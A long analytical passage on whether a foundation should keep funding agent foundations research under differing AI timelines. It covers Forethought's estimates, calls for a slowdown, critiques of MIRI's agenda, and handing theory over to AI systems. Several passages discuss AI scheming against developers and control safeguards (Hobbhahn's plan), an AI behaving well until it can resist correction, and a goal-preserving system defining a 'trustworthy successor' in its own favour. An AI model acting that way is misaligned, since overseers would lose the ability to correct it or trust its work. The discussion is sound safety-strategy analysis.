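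Longer timelines leave more time to gather money and people. The effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates it would have between two and six times today's resources after eight years. People would also understand the problem better by then. Progress after automation would probably be slower too, so institutions would have more warning and might be able to use many AI systems to work on safety.

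But each person can add less if timelines are long. Governments and other donors would have longer to notice the problem and might deal with much of it themselves. People who now work closely with the leading AI companies might lose their influence by then, especially if a government takes over the work or Chinese companies move ahead.

Forethought's less familiar argument concerns what happens after people avoid an AI takeover. Preventing one is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. The value of work against takeover is therefore

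reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if no takeover happens

The note's authors, Mia and Will, estimated the second factor separately. Each multiplied four probabilities: that a tiny group doesn't seize nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough of the people with power have good values, and that they don't go badly wrong in developing those values or in bargaining with others. For 2035, Mia's estimate was

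0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 ≈ 0.27

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, but this doesn't change the order. Both thought 2035 was the best of the three dates. An earlier date makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and a later date gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence.

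Will's estimates are much lower than Mia's, but only the ratios matter for comparing dates. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Mia's figures, and 1.54 times as much on Will's.

The foundation would still have to weight each scenario by its probability. If it thought the 2027 scenario was three times as likely as the 2035 one, work aimed at 2035 would have to reduce risk by 2.3 times as many percentage points as work aimed at 2027 to be equally valuable on Mia's figures (3 × 0.21 / 0.27), and by 1.9 times as many on Will's.

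Forethought concluded that experienced people who can start at once should probably focus on short timelines, because the extra risk they can reduce there outweighs the difference in value. It concluded that funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year or two. Forethought tentatively favoured dates around 2045 for work on making the future go better after people avoid a takeover.

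By this advice, the foundation should aim at 2035 as a funder. But its theorists are experienced and could start on something else immediately, so they should aim at 2027 if they would be good at the more urgent work. Forethought also observes that people can't always postpone work for long timelines without losing something. The foundation, for example, can invest its money until 2031, but it can't save up five theorists' working time.

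The theorists expect to finish in 2036, a year after the scenario in which Forethought thinks a funder has the most leverage. A ten-year programme would gain little from that scenario unless the work went faster than expected or something delayed AI.

Forethought called its work a rough research note and said it was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. Mia and Will described several of their numbers as guesses that they couldn't fully explain, and thought that on another day they might have rated 2027 highest. They cared more that people take the value of the future into account than that they accept these figures. METR's later report doesn't directly affect the estimates, because they describe what each scenario would be like, not how likely it is.

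### Capable AI soon, superintelligence much later

A single date for "advanced AI" can obscure a long gap between the first AI system that does most intellectual work and one far more intelligent than people. In a comment on Nesov's post, the policy researcher David Manheim argued that superintelligence could be far off even if an early form of general AI arrives soon, and that aligning the early systems wouldn't necessarily solve the problems of superintelligence. He thought people undervalued research that would matter in such cases because they treated the outcome they found most likely as certain.

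Agent foundations is largely about systems that their designers can't predict, so its deadline may be the arrival of superintelligence rather than the first AI that can do an office job. If AI can do office jobs in 2029 but superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2042, a theorem finished in 2036 would still be six years early.

Let a be the chance that AI able to do most intellectual work arrives within ten years, and let g be the chance that superintelligence nevertheless takes more than ten. The chance that the theorists finish before superintelligence arrives is then

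(1 − a) + a × g

If a is 80 per cent and g is 10 per cent, this comes to 28 per cent. If g is 25 per cent instead, it comes to 40 per cent, double the original 20 per cent. The foundation could therefore have good reason to keep the programme even if it expected very capable AI by 2030.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a much shorter gap because AI systems that speed up AI research create a feedback loop. In one simple model that Lifland and colleagues used, superintelligence arrives in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain this loop. Mowshowitz likewise expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do everything else.

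The length of the gap depends on whether something else holds research back, such as a shortage of computing power, slow experiments or the limits Trammell described on dividing up work. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. A long gap remains possible, though nobody has a good way to estimate g.

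A gap would also be less useful to the theorists than the same number of years before capable AI. A badly aligned early system might do enormous damage without being superintelligent, and the companies that built it would have had to rely on other safety methods.

### How much time the calls for a slowdown would add

People can also lengthen timelines deliberately. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to control how quickly the most capable systems advance. In December he published a second part listing five things legislation should include, as thezvi reports in *AI #197* (2026). Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, went further in November. Speaking for himself, he called for a pause with no fixed length, to last until alignment and security were in a much better state.

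The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* would use international regulation to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* (2026) in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues said that the ideal would be an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, while MIRI wants an indefinite halt.

A two-year pause delays AI by two years, whenever it was due. Slowing progress delays AI more the further away it was. If a rule halves the speed of progress from the start of 2027, AI that was two years away at that point becomes four years away, and AI that was six years away becomes twelve years away.

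The October 2025 Metaculus forecast gives a rough idea of how much a two-year pause or a halved pace would help theorists who finish at the end of 2036. The pause makes the difference only if AI would otherwise have arrived in 2035 or 2036, which has about a 4 per cent chance in the forecast. Halving the pace makes the difference if AI would otherwise have arrived from 2032 to 2036, which has about a 15 per cent chance. The two-year pause would help a three-year project ending in 2029 more than it would help these theorists, because AI had about a 13 per cent chance of arriving in 2028 or 2029.

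One or two extra years are therefore unlikely to be enough for research that needs ten. On the AI Futures Project's forecasts, they would mostly delay AI's arrival from 2027 to 2028 or 2029, when the theorists would have barely started. The extra time would help a theorist who was already close to finishing, or one whose partial results were useful, such as a proof that a particular way of checking an AI system can't work.

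An agreement like Plan A would last long enough only if the research programme was ready when it began. If governments signed one in 2028 and it held until 2040, theorists who had worked since 2026 would finish in 2036, four years before it ended. If the foundation had closed the programme and needed three years after the signing to rebuild it, the new group would start in 2031 and finish in 2041, a year after the agreement ended.

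Nobody has announced a slowdown of that length, and a fragile agreement might collapse after a year or two. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if AI takes longer. The theorists' work alone fails the first test, and funding only urgent work would fail the second. A foundation could pass both by putting most of its money into urgent work and keeping a small theoretical programme, provided the programme didn't take people the urgent work badly needed.

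## What the same money and people could do instead

The break-even rule assumed that the programme's money and people could do one unit of good elsewhere until 2031. The real figure depends on whether urgent safety work is short of money or of people, and on what the theorists would do if the foundation stopped paying them. Some critics think agent foundations is aimed at the wrong problem. If they are right, almost any other safety research would be a better use of the money.

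### Research that comes too early

Ord's 2014 essay listed serial depth as a reason to start some research early, but it mostly argued for delaying specific research. He wrote that people are nearsighted about time and see a danger more clearly as it gets closer. In his example, someone spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer and may then discover that another risk was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her part anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

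He made an exception for what he called course setting, self-improvement and growth, meaning work that changes the direction of later efforts, improves people's abilities or brings in more people. An hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Nearsightedness is also not much of a problem for money, because people can spend it on whatever turns out to matter.

Most of agent foundations is direct research on particular dangers, such as a theorem about trusting a successor, and Ord would have left that kind of work until later. He allowed for early research that showed whether a risk was real, gave the subject academic standing or helped to attract people. The 2014 agenda may have done some of this for AI safety, but the field no longer depends on agent foundations for it. By Ord's reasoning, some of what theorists do is still worth doing early. They train students,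 and they sometimes prove that an approach can't work, which helps other researchers choose a direction.

When Ord was writing, surveyed experts expected roughly human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, so most of the risk seemed 25 to 35 years away. If AI able to do most intellectual work arrives in 2029, research done now is already late and nearsightedness hardly matters, but it is still a problem if that AI arrives in 2045. This is a difficulty for the theorists, who need the later date to have time to finish.

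For a rough estimate, suppose research loses a constant percentage of its value for each year it is done too early, and work done 30 years early is worth a tenth as much. Work done five years early is then worth about 68 per cent as much. In the earlier example, the live programme was worth 9 units on long timelines and a restarted one 4.5. If the restarted programme has five more years of knowledge to draw on, its value rises to about 6.6. Closing then loses 2.4 units, plus the 0.5 needed to restart, and the probability of long timelines needed to justify keeping the theorists rises from 0.2 to about 0.35. This probably overstates the effect, since theorists who stay can also change direction as they learn. Ord did not derive the figure of a tenth from data.

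### Work that can't wait

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, asked what an AI company should do if it expected to build AGI by 2027 and refused to delay by more than three months. He assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in alignment by then. He thought the company would at least have to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research wasn't scheming, or secretly working against its developers.

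His top priorities were for developers to keep the models' written reasoning readable and honest, watch it closely, and design safeguards that hold even if a model is scheming. He gave lower priority to research on interpretability, which examines what happens inside a model, and on methods such as debate. He wanted that research to continue but thought that "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". Interpretability researchers already work on real models, so if their research is too slow for 2027, agent foundations research is much too slow.

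Many of the projects he wanted were ready to start. One was to search 100 million real responses from AI models for anything resembling scheming. Another was to build hundreds of tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

Some urgent work also has a long lead time. Hobbhahn doubted that companies could put the strictest security recommendations into practice within two or three years. He suspected that companies would have to start developing some security measures now to have them ready when AI automates their research. A foundation that wants to fund slow work before it is too late could therefore fund security instead of theory.

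This makes a strong case for moving all of the money. If AI arrives in 2027, a better way to catch scheming could help immediately. If it arrives in 2045, the method may be out of date, but the people who developed it will have nearly twenty years of experience, and the AI systems they made safer may have helped with theory in the meantime. A theorem due in 2036 helps only if timelines are long, the theorem works, and developers use it. Forethought similarly advises that experienced people who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines.

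The foundation couldn't pay for everything on Hobbhahn's list, because only the companies can secure their models or search their customers' conversations. One reader pointed out that his plan assumed governments wouldn't act in time, and suggested demonstrating dangerous capabilities, explaining the risks to senior officials and preparing for emergencies. A foundation could support most of that without a company's permission.

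Another writer on alignment read the responses to Hobbhahn and found fairly complete plans for control (safeguards that assume a model may be scheming) and for interpretability. But the writer thought these could only support and back up alignment, and that nobody had a good enough plan for alignment itself. Agent foundations is partly an attempt to provide one, though it has little chance of doing so by 2027.

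### How crowded each field is

An extra researcher usually adds less to a crowded field than to a small one. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time people work on iterative alignment, which adjusts existing models until they behave better. It estimates that 10 to 50 work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Safety teams made up less than 5 per cent of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1 per cent at one of them.

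Agent foundations is much smaller, judging by the publications in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The review lists ten on agent foundations in the narrow sense, four on trusting a successor, ten on natural abstractions and six on the learning-theoretic agenda. These 30 are about 4 per cent of the roughly 770 entries it sorts by subject. Sparse coding, a single technique for studying the inside of a model, has 44.

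Publications are a poor guide to headcount in a subject where one proof can take years. The directory's compilers also spent only about two hours on each entry, and a reader reported that three titles in an unrelated section seemed to be invented, although their links were correct. They estimated that natural abstractions has one to ten full-time researchers. If the same is true of each of the four groups, between 4 and 40 people work on agent foundations in the broad sense, and the foundation's five theorists are at least an eighth of them.

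Suppose each doubling of a field's workforce adds the same amount of good, multiplied by the field's importance. One more person's contribution is then proportional to the field's importance divided by the number of people in it. With 500 people in iterative alignment and 40 in agent foundations, iterative alignment would have to be more than 12.5 times as important for an extra person to do more good there. But a sensible foundation wouldn't put its money into the most crowded alternative. An extra person would do more good in an urgent field of 40 people even if that field were only slightly more important than agent foundations. So the small size of agent foundations is a good reason not to move its theorists into routine work at large companies, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of a neglected part of urgent safety work.

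Budgets differ even more than headcounts. In 2016 MIRI spent about $2 million a year in total. Its director, Soares, said that $3 million to $4 million would pay for 13 to 17 researchers and their support staff, or around $230,000 per researcher, which is close to what the foundation pays. Coefficient Giving's $160 million commitment to Resolution would fund the foundation's programme for 160 years. A field that can attract grants that large may need a few good people more than another $1 million a year.

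### Money, theorists and mentors

Money is the easiest resource to redirect. PIBBSS estimated that supporting a junior researcher for six months costs $50,000, so $1 million would support ten for a year, and a foundation could hire them for whatever work seemed most urgent. Theorists may be less useful elsewhere. Someone who has spent ten years on logic may be a mediocre engineer, and may prefer to leave AI safety rather than retrain.

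When the large funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, its staff guessed that supporting MIRI would increase the total number of safety researchers without generally drawing people away from places where they would do more good, such as the top AI companies. If that is still true, keeping the theorists uses money the foundation could spend elsewhere, but takes little working time away from more useful research.

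It can include this in the break-even rule by splitting the opportunity cost C into two parts:

C = m + f × e × w

Here m is the good the money would do if the foundation spent it on other people, and w is the good all five theorists would do if other employers hired them for urgent work and they were as productive as people trained for it. The fraction who would take such jobs is f, and their productivity relative to those trained people is e.

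Let m be 0.6 units and w be 0.8. If half of the theorists moved and were half as productive, C would be 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Closing the programme would still lose 5 units on long timelines, so the foundation should keep it if it puts the probability of long timelines above 0.16. If everyone moved and was fully productive, C would be 1.4 and the threshold would be 0.28. The foundation can estimate f and e better by asking the theorists what they would do next.

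The second case is more plausible than it was in 2016, because a mathematician no longer has to choose between agent foundations and engineering. She could work on the complexity theory behind debate, on heuristic arguments, or on singular learning theory, as Liokumovich did during his PIBBSS fellowship. These are all closer to today's models. AI agents that write code may also make it easier for a theorist to run experiments. Hobbhahn suggested, though he hadn't thought it through, that if AI will soon do much of the research, people might do better to concentrate on conceptual work and write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out.

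Mentors are harder to replace than money or junior researchers, and AI safety organisations already have too few. A senior theorist may not be able to supervise experiments well, so other fields lose little of her own work if she stays in agent foundations. The students she attracts are more adaptable. A talented 24-year-old mathematician could probably learn interpretability about as easily as decision theory, and each year she spends on decision theory takes a year from the urgent work. The trainees the foundation is most likely to lose may therefore also be those other fields could use best.

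### Is agent foundations aimed at the wrong problem?

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) calls this kind of research one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for the central part of its agenda, including logical uncertainty, decision theory and trust in a successor.

Open Philanthropy's review is the most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research agenda. MIRI chose five of its best recent results for it. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) divided four of the papers between them, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who later led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

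The reviewers mostly found the five results technically nontrivial but unimpressive. An exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, the only one of the five about how a program can reason about programs like itself, which the foundation's theorists also study. Overall, the advisers thought the five results were roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, though not all of it on this research.

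MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. This makes their verdict weaker evidence. Suppose Open Philanthropy initially gives the research a 30 per cent chance of success, and reviewers would dislike 80 per cent of programmes that eventually succeed and 95 per cent of those that never do. A bad review should then lower its estimate only to about 27 per cent. The sample also favoured newer staff, at Open Philanthropy's request, and the fifth result, logical induction, was still unpublished and not externally reviewed.

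The advisers were more united about the work's relevance. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's systems, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That period ends in 2036, when the theorists hope to finish, so this judgement mainly applies to cases where they would be too late anyway. Open Philanthropy also thought agent foundations was less promising than other research in general, but called this view particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

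Dewey explained his doubts about the research in 2017. He thought the best argument for it was that people who don't understand how a powerful AI system should reason will make mistakes in designing it, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic. He agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying, but he couldn't find a case where a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. The best-known description, AIXI, is an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, and engineers don't use it to build anything.

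Dewey estimated that if nobody did much other alignment research, mature agent foundations research would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because other people would do such research. He had more hope for systems that learn to reason from human examples and feedback, and that check with people when they are unsure. If this approach failed because people lacked a deeper theory, he expected the problem would probably show up in earlier, weaker systems.

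A warning of that kind would help only if it came early enough. If an alarming failure occurred in 2028, a foundation that had closed its programme would still have to wait until 2041 for a theorem. Dewey also accepted that some failures might never appear in weaker systems. For example, an AI system might behave well until it was capable enough to stop people from correcting it.

Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas AI researchers already used. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better showed what basic theory could do. As an example of a small early mistake with lasting effects, he described a 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later. He wrote that MIRI chose problems whose solutions might help with many kinds of failure at once, so critics shouldn't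 expect each theorem to prevent a particular accident.

Dewey's 10 per cent has the same effect in the break-even rule as a one in ten chance that developers would use a successful theory. The foundation should therefore close the programme, however likely long timelines are. To bring the threshold back to 0.2, a successful and useful theory would have to be worth 300 units, meaning it would do as much good as 300 similar five-year budgets spent elsewhere. Someone who thinks the theory could prevent human extinction might accept that figure. Dewey himself wanted funders to support some of this research, partly because so few others would.

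### Weak feedback from real systems

The complaint that theory gets too little feedback also implies that it may go in the wrong direction. One critic argued that for every simplified model that captures a complicated system, a million similar ones don't, and researchers can only find out which kind they have by running experiments. The critic compared agent foundations to string theory, where physicists have developed beautiful mathematics for decades and still disagree about whether it describes the world.

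Another reader thought this exaggerated the problem, because researchers usually have to choose between a few plausible models. A defender of natural abstractions argued that experimenters need theory too. They can't search a model for deception until they know what deception would look like inside it, and a definition that applies only to today's models may soon be useless.

Defenders also point out that computer scientists worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone could build the machines. That is a good example of theory preceding engineering, but those scientists started from quantum mechanics, which physicists had tested for decades. Agent foundations researchers have no equally well-tested theory of agents to start from, so they have more ways to go wrong without noticing.

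### Manheim's defence of mathematical work

In 2023 Manheim answered Yudkowsky's view that timelines had become too short for agent foundations to have much effect. He pointed to uncertain timelines and the separate problem of superintelligence, and also argued that theory helps practical researchers by identifying problems before they appear. His examples were Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people or machines optimise for it, and worries about deceptive AI, both of which had later led to experiments.

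A reader objected that these ideas came from careful thinking in ordinary language and owed little to mathematics. Manheim replied that the reader was defining the field too narrowly, since people in agent foundations had done that work. If he is right, the field's best results so far may be clear descriptions of problems. Describing a problem clearly takes far less time than a ten-year search for a theorem, so these results support employing people who think about foundations more than they support this programme.

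Manheim accepted that it would be foolish to neglect work that is critical in the next decade. But he thought moving resources to language-model safety would make sense only if that field were still badly short of money, or if mathematicians were just as well suited to it. He said neither was true.

The point about money looks stronger now, after grants such as Resolution's, although neglected groups may still need funding. The point about people looks weaker, because mathematicians can now do so much alignment research outside agent foundations. Many forecasts have also become shorter, so a programme that ends in 2036 is less likely to finish in time. On the other hand, when Manheim wrote, OpenAI had just announced Superalignment, its attempt to work out how to align superintelligence. By the end of 2025, Arb Research could find no named successor to it. Funders who had expected OpenAI to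 solve the long-term problem now have less reason to expect that.

Manheim's final argument was that mathematical safety research is among the kinds of work least likely to speed up dangerous AI. One reader partly disagreed, having avoided publishing several ideas for over a year because they seemed relevant to building more capable systems. Theories of planning and search can help engineers as well as safety researchers. But most agent foundations results are far from practical use, so the risk is probably small for now.

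### Keeping part of the programme

The foundation could keep the programme open with fewer theorists. In 2017 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, proposed treating safety research as a portfolio. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, she argued that an approach is worth supporting if it covers reasonable assumptions that other groups aren't exploring, as MIRI's did. By this standard, funding the first theorist is worth more than funding the fifth, and funding any of the five is worth less now that Resolution has its own team.

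Dewey had a similar idea of how large the field should be. He wanted enough research to go on producing evidence about whether it applied to advanced AI, and to let other researchers come across it. If the work was more important than it seemed, people would then probably find out. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this. The foundation could trim its own programme to the same standard:

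| What the foundation keeps until 2031 | Cost over five years | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All five theorists | $5 million | Nothing left for urgent work |
| Two theorists and two six-month fellowships a year | $2.5 million | Slower research |
| Two theorists | $2 million | Few newcomers learn the subject |
| One theorist and two six-month fellowships a year | $1.5 million | The programme ends if one person leaves |
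| Two months of writing by all five, then nothing | About $170,000 | Nobody is left to teach or to judge new work |

These figures use $200,000 a year for each theorist and PIBBSS's $50,000 for each fellowship. If the foundation didn't fund two theorists and the fellowships, it would free half a million dollars a year, enough to pay five junior researchers to do urgent work.

The foundation should choose which theorists to keep by weighing their theoretical work against what else they could do, so it may not keep the best ones. Suppose one theorist does excellent work on trust but would be hopeless at experiments, while a slightly better theorist could also become a very good interpretability researcher. The foundation should keep the first and help the second move into interpretability. Even if it keeps a small team, it should pay for the written record before anyone leaves.

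Fellowships would let newcomers try the subject without committing to it, and those who left after six months could take some of its ideas into other safety research. Fellows need a mentor, though, so the foundation can't replace its whole staff with them.

Prizes need no permanent staff. MIRI told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million into prizes for open technical questions in AI safety. A funder pays nothing if nobody solves the problem, but the problem must be precise and someone must be able to check the answer. Prizes would suit repairing a known gap in a proof better than searching for a good definition of trust.

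Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI show how a doubtful funder can proceed in stages. In 2016 its staff considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. They said they would probably renew the grant the next year, but were unlikely to keep doing so after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. MIRI published its paper on logical induction that September. The next grant was $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017), and another $2.65 million over two years followed in 2019 (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). These grants funded MIRI as a whole, which by then had a second research programme, so their size doesn't prove that the funder had come to believe in agent foundations.

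The foundation could set a clearer condition than "a stronger case." Dewey said he would be most likely to change his mind if researchers used a complete mathematical description of reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The foundation could fund two theorists for two years and ask them to try this with one of their results.

Suppose a programme that will eventually succeed has a 40 per cent chance of passing such a test within two years, and one that will never succeed has a 5 per cent chance. If the foundation initially gives the programme a 30 per cent chance of success, a pass would raise that estimate to 77 per cent and a failure would lower it to 21 per cent. With the rest of the original break-even example unchanged, a pass would lower the probability of long timelines at which the full programme is justified from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent. A failure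 would raise that threshold to about 27 per cent, so a foundation that put long timelines at 30 per cent should still keep paying, while one that put them at 25 per cent should stop.

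## Whether AI systems could finish or replace the work

The break-even rule has so far assumed that if the foundation closes its programme, only people can make up the lost work. AI systems may soon be able to do some of it. Vladimir Nesov argued in April 2025 that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is worth developing, because people could give it to capable AI systems to continue. One could also draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that the five theorists should stop now, since a model in 2031 might redo everything they had done by then in a few weeks.

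Suppose that AI makes this kind of research five times as fast from 2031. If the foundation keeps its theorists, they finish half of their ten-year programme by then and the other half in 2032. If it closes the programme and starts again in 2031, it spends three years finding and training a new group and two on the research, and has the result in 2036. Rebuilding the group accounts for three of the four years of delay, and the research not done before 2031 accounts for the other. AI could therefore make the early theorems much less valuable while people who understood the subject were still hard to replace. If the AI systems didn't need such people, closing the programme would delay the result by only a year.

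### The case for an unfinished agenda

When AI systems can first do alignment research, someone will have to decide what they work on. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov argues that people must already understand a question fairly well to direct AI systems towards it effectively. If nobody has worked on agent foundations by then, people will have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about which problems need solving.

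The instruction "make sure your successor is safe" gives a model little guidance. A theorist could instead ask it to start from Demski and colleagues' theorem about an agent that chooses one action at a time, and to replace the assumption that the agent's choices already fit together with an assumption that a real program could meet. Theorists had to work on the Löbian obstacle for more than a decade before they could write that instruction.

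Nesov applies his argument mainly to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability and control research may be useful soon without being handed off to AI systems. The argument doesn't depend on long timelines. If capable AI arrives in 2029, the theorists won't have proved their theorem, but three years of narrowing down the question could still help whoever uses those systems to continue the work.

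One of his readers made a similar case for research on ageing, where scientists have to follow people for decades. The argument is stronger for ageing research than for theory, because even a brilliant AI system can't produce forty years of medical records in a week, but it might rediscover a theoretical result like the Löbian obstacle in a minute.

### Who decides what AI researchers work on

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that the agenda would achieve nothing unless the AI systems doing research pursued it. He expected the leaders of AI companies to decide what those systems worked on, or to defer to systems that decided for themselves. If the leaders didn't respect agent foundations, the theorists' work would probably be wasted, though the AI systems might see its value and persuade them. Jurkovic therefore wanted the theorists to build credibility and agree on how their work would help.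 He also thought there might be a period when AI systems could carry out research but not manage it, during which companies would hire experts to supervise them. People without recognised credentials or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get those jobs.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought company leaders would hardly matter because no company stays far ahead for long, and researchers outside the companies need only one of them to keep selling access to nearly its best model. They can use that model to work on whatever they like. On this view, theorists should learn to use AI systems well for research instead of trying to convince executives.

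Lucas Teixeira objected that AI companies own most of the computing power and would keep it for their own research once AI could speed up that research. Alignment research done elsewhere might go faster than before and still finish too late. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would be short of computing power. Thane Ruthenis thought companies might stop selling their best models because customers could use them for cyberattacks or the companies could make more money by using the models themselves. He added that if progress accelerated, a 90-day lag behind the leading company could mean a much weaker model.

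Events in 2026 gave some support to both Wentworth and Ruthenis. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that by late November OpenAI had still not released the model behind its recent mathematical results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. But they could have another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, do $3,000 worth of work on each of their research questions. A foundation that spends $1 million a year could pay for many such projects.

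The agenda also needs only one willing user and may already have one in Resolution, so Jurkovic's worry applies less to this subject than it did when he wrote.

### Whether a hand-off could do harm

Another reader told Nesov that the AI systems he wanted to use would be misaligned and untrustworthy, and that his argument mostly made theorists feel better about their existing work. The first objection is awkward for agent foundations because theorists would be asking a system they can't yet trust to work out when people should trust such systems.

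Proofs are a partial exception, since anyone who can check a proof doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. But checking a proof doesn't show that its definitions are the right ones. A system acting to preserve its own goals could propose a definition of "trustworthy successor" that its preferred successor would meet, and then prove correct theorems about it.

Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines make this research about ten times less useful. He also worried that if current work in agent foundations points in the wrong direction, giving it to AI systems could entrench its mistakes. He thought people might do better to hand over less, perhaps only advice on how to do and check research. He suspected motivated reasoning too, because researchers who have spent years on slow theory would naturally like an argument that it still matters.

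Another reply suggested that theorists who expect a hand-off to AI systems should develop ways to verify an approach, so that other people can hand it over safely, and should find out early whether it can work. The foundation's five theorists could start with the assumptions that look hardest to justify and leave the routine proofs for later.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by its unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families because several can concern the same discovery. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent, but Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised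 people to treat this as unverified until others could use the model (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of their release. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Sutherland told reporters he expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

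If each family answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for about one problem in eleven. A theorist couldn't expect the same odds on her own problem. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that OpenAI published the results it judged significant, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

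Even so, this progress is much faster than most forecasts of theoretical work allow for. In February, an earlier OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems and probably got at least five right, although experts rejected one proof that OpenAI had been confident about (Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*). Bergal estimates that people would resolve about 6 per cent of conjectures in ten years.

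Mathematicians who studied a result by another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, told Scientific American that it was less novel than it first seemed. Its main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. An AI system can do a lot by combining published ideas in a subject with a century of literature, but agent foundations has far fewer papers to draw on.

### Alignment research with a score to improve

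Researchers at Anthropic have tested AI systems on alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten faults in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes or lying under pressure. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to retrain the model, and tested them in training runs of about half an hour. The copies received scores on several public benchmarks, shared their results, and repeated the process for up to two days.

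The best methods reduced all ten faults, and they still worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven faults the researchers worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the highest of about 150 noisy attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

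The agents in the experiment did about equally well in the 30 runs that started from a person's idea and the 30 in which they chose their own direction, which bears on Nesov's argument. If the same were true of theory, an unfinished human agenda would add nothing. But people had already chosen the benchmarks, which defined exactly what counted as success, and all the agents read the same human literature. Nobody has a benchmark for a theory of trust, so a clear statement of the problem may be most of what people can contribute.

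The same comparison suggests that a mistaken agenda needn't do lasting harm. The agents had to try the human idea first but could drop it if something else clearly worked better. Without a score showing that the idea was failing, they might have kept it much longer.

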